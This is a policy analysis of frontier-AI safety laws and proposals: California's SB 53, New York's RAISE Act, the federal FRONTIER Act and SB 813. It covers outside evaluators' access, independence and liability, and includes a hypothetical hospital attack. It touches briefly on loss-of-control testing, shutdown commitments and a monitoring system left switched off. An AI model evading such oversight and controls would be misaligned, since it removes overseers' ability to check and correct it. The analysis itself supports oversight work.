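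SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own framework, but lets the developer decide what the framework says. A developer breaks the law if its framework requires it to pause at a certain threshold and it doesn't, but it can remove that requirement beforehand if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not bind the company under the statute.

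New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a court might have had to decide whether a developer's tests justified releasing a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would replace most of the text with rules modelled on California's, and they removed the prohibition. The remaining differences from California's law are modest. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

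The Illinois legislature went further in 2026 with SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the laws. Zweifel-Keegan describes its requirement for independent audits as the main difference from the other two. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own plan can catch a skipped test but has no reason to object to a plan that is too weak.

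### The attempts to override state law

No federal statute overrides these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission with a proposed policy statement in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. A developer that ignored SB 53 because of them would be taking a considerable risk.

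The leading proposal for a federal law is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her change would leave developers with much the same mixture of rules that the industry wanted Congress to replace.

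The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the outcome uncertain under divided government.

| Law or proposal | Must the developer test? | Must the model reach a certain result? | Must the developer follow its own plan? | Status in early December 2026 |
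|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No fixed result, but the developer must mitigate the risks | The article doesn't mention one | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, usually with outside evaluators as well | The risks must be acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Yes | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | As its plan provides | No | Yes, and publish it | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As its plan provides | No | Yes, and publish it | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
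| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, and the largest developers need a licensed evaluator | The evaluator judges whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Yes, and publish it | Pending in the House |

### What the FRONTIER Act would ask of an evaluator

Under the bill, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The evaluator would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only employees use.

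Under the bill's unusual standard, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths, and an evaluator thinks the model will save 200 lives through medical research. On a simple comparison, the risk is acceptable. Many people would reject that conclusion, particularly if the people endangered by the attack are not the ones who get the medicine. The comparison also requires specialists in testing for dangerous abilities to forecast medical progress, and they may be no better at that than anyone else.

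In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King supports licensing because the alternative is to write detailed technical standards into a statute, where they would soon be out of date. This is a good argument for letting evaluators choose the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much danger the public should accept, which is a political question.

### Who chooses the evaluator and what it may see

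The developer chooses the outside evaluator under every arrangement described here, although the European Commission and the US government could order further tests. Under the EU's Code, a signatory needs independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk unless its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the signatory searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies.

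Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. METR, the non-profit that disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report, doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would pay its auditor, but the amount couldn't depend on the audit's findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The developer therefore couldn't pay a bonus for a favorable report, but the auditor could still fear losing next year's contract, especially if only a few companies are large enough to need a licensed evaluator and each provides much of that evaluator's income.

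The bill would give evaluators much more access than the external interface most of them get today. A licensed evaluator could demand unredacted documents and speak to staff, and would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections that such audits could expose trade secrets. The bill partly addresses these objections by letting developers impose security rules. For the yearly audits, developers could require evaluators to read documents on the premises without taking notes.

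Outside evaluators can get less access than a company has voluntarily promised. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. thezvi calls this an excellent commitment but writes that the companies have not fully kept it in practice, because they also have intellectual property to protect.

Evaluators with little access usually say so. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it had only a few weeks and limited information, and it warned that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risk. SCHUFA similarly says that its score is only an aid to the bank, but METR had more reason to say this because it couldn't see how OpenAI would use the result. A problem arises if the developer quotes the favourable finding in its announcement and leaves the limits to an appendix.

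### An evaluator that can report but not stop

No law now in force lets an outside evaluator block a release. An evaluator can refuse to endorse the model, or it can publish a critical report if its contract allows. Anthropic could read METR's doubts about the research threshold and still reach its own conclusion.

The FRONTIER Act would give a licensed evaluator an indirect way to stop a model. If the evaluator found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that the safeguards were inadequate, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The final decision would belong to an official who answers to the public, which seems right for an order that could cost a company billions.

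For dangers that are serious but not imminent, the procedure is slower. The evaluator sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. This procedure does not stop the developer from releasing the model in the meantime. Regular reports are due at least every six months, and at OpenAI's recent pace, a developer could release two new models in that time. The evaluator would have to issue an extra report if it found that its earlier conclusion no longer held.

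### A certificate as a defence in court

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they submit to outside certification. The best-known example is California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models against standards that those bodies wrote. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves everything else. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

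A weaker version would give the developer a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care. The injured person could still win by proving carelessness, which claimants in ordinary negligence cases must prove anyway, so the presumption formally changes little. But it could influence a jury, and a court might require stronger evidence of carelessness than usual.

There is a reasonable case for such protection. Judges and juries know little about testing AI models, and they see a case only after harm has occurred, when the danger may look more obvious than it did at the time. A specialist body can examine a model beforehand and revise its standards as models change. A developer that now gains nothing in court from an expensive audit would have a reason to pay for one. Smaller companies might benefit the most because they can't afford years of litigation over what counts as reasonable care.

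A developer that wants protection has a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Suppose each of five certifiers has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. If their errors are independent and the developer can try all five, the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Certifiers that want more customers may also relax their standards, as critics accused rating agencies of doing before the financial crisis. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning the certifier or making developers disclose every failed attempt. The FRONTIER Act would make a bad report hard to hide by requiring that reports go to the government at once, but the developer could still ask several evaluators about their methods before hiring one.

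A certificate also covers only what somebody thought to test. If users later find a new way to make the model help with attacks, the developer is best able to fix it quickly, but a complete defence gives it less reason to do so. The injured person had no part in choosing the certifier. The Australian councils could at least sue the agency whose rating had misled them.

It is also unclear whether anyone is ready to issue certificates. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal law because the proposal works out the override of state laws in far more detail than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Until those exist, lawmakers would be granting immunity in exchange for certificates of unknown quality. Virginia has been more cautious. Future of Privacy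 Forum reports that early versions of the state's SB 384 would have licensed evaluators, but that the act as passed only orders a study of the idea.

### Immunity for the evaluator instead

The FRONTIER Act takes the idea of licensed evaluators from this line of thinking, but it would make the evaluator, not the developer, immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model the evaluator assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that the evaluator caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an attack caused $2 billion in property damage but hurt nobody, the victims could recover nothing from the evaluator, even if it had lied in its report.

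Evaluators probably need some protection from liability. An evaluator with a few dozen staff could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and if it had to, no insurer would cover it and nobody would do the work. But a cap on damages would also deal with that problem, and a careless evaluator would still lose money.

The bill relies on the licence instead. An evaluator could lose it if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This is a serious threat to a company whose only business is evaluation. The rule may also encourage evaluators to list every conceivable weakness, because a warning protects them even if it is one of 200 and the developer can't tell which ones matter.

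If a legislature combined SB 813's defence for developers with the FRONTIER Act's immunity for evaluators, a person injured by a certified model might have nobody to sue. That would recreate the gap that the Court of Justice tried to close in the SCHUFA case. The combination is plausible because the two ideas come from overlapping groups of people.

### Amodei's five principles and Sacks's objection

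Calls for mandatory testing became more common during 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The body would begin with voluntary reviews before release and might later make them a condition of market access.

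Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from 30 November, is more specific. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises Amodei's five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block training or release if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept pace.

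Unlike any of the American laws, the last principle would require a result. It would also move part of the release decision from the developer to the state. The waiting period would give outsiders time to do their work before the company built on the model. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

Amodei takes the opposite view on liability from the supporters of SB 813, even though he heads a company that would benefit from immunity. In the essay, which thezvi quotes, he writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault and federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. thezvi agrees with this position but doubts that the tests and audits would have much force, because a developer that complied only in form could write a risk report that satisfied almost any specification.

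David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out rivals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes the central argument that compliance imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small makers of custom models can't. For example, a compliance cost of $20 million a year (an invented figure) would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million.

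Sacks also said that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to start at 10^25 operations. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, the leading models use about 100 times as many, and Sacks fears that a start-up that only adapted a free model of that size would inherit all the duties.

This is a strong objection to a low threshold based on computing power alone, but a much weaker one to testing requirements in general, since legislators can add other conditions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up would need an auditor only if it also had large revenues and had spent at least $1 billion on AI. Under the Commission's guidelines on the EU rules, a company that adapts a model generally counts as its developer only if the adaptation took more than a third of the computing power used for the original model. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to read its drafts closely,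 but it doesn't show that the tests are useless.

Exempting small companies is also risky, because a small developer could publish a dangerous model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. Legislators could require a cheap first test of every powerful model and a full audit only of those with alarmingly high scores.

Others think Amodei's plan is far too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Even under a ban, someone would have to test which models are that powerful.

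### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The developers that signed promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have a way to shut them down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that non-sensitive results will go into a public repository in a standard format. This would help outsiders notice when a developer changes its tests between models.

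In the AI safety declaration, the governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. They were right to raise the question, but the declaration leaves it unresolved and isn't binding. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau doesn't object to the text but says it will never work without regulators to follow it up.

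### When an evaluator should share responsibility

In a hypothetical case, criminals use a newly released model to shut down a chain of hospitals. Two outside evaluators had examined the model. The first had two weeks of access through an external interface, ran 40 tasks and accurately reported that the model completed 12. The second spent three months inside the company with full access to its records and certified that the safeguards were adequate, knowing that the developer would release the model based on the certificate. The second evaluator's staff had overlooked logs showing that the main monitoring system was often switched off.

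The first evaluator should owe the hospitals nothing, because it measured something correctly and the developer decided what the measurement meant. The second evaluator made the judgment the release depended on, and it had everything it needed to get it right. Its position is similar to that of Standard & Poor's, which knew that buyers would rely on its rating and failed to make an easy check. The size of the evaluator's fee or the wording of a disclaimer should make little difference.

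An evaluator can share responsibility without having complete access or influence, but how much it had of each should affect how much it owes. Suppose the hospitals lose $300 million and a court finds the second evaluator 10% at fault. The evaluator could pay $30 million and the developer the remaining $270 million. If necessary, the evaluator's payment could be capped at an amount an insurer would cover. If the cap were $10 million, the developer should pay $290 million, because it chose the evaluator and earned the money from the release.

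An evaluator can fairly be held liable only if it was free to reach an unfavorable conclusion. It needs a fee that doesn't depend on its findings and a right to report them to someone who can stop the release. If the evaluator clearly warned both the developer and the regulator, and the developer released the model anyway, the evaluator should not be liable.
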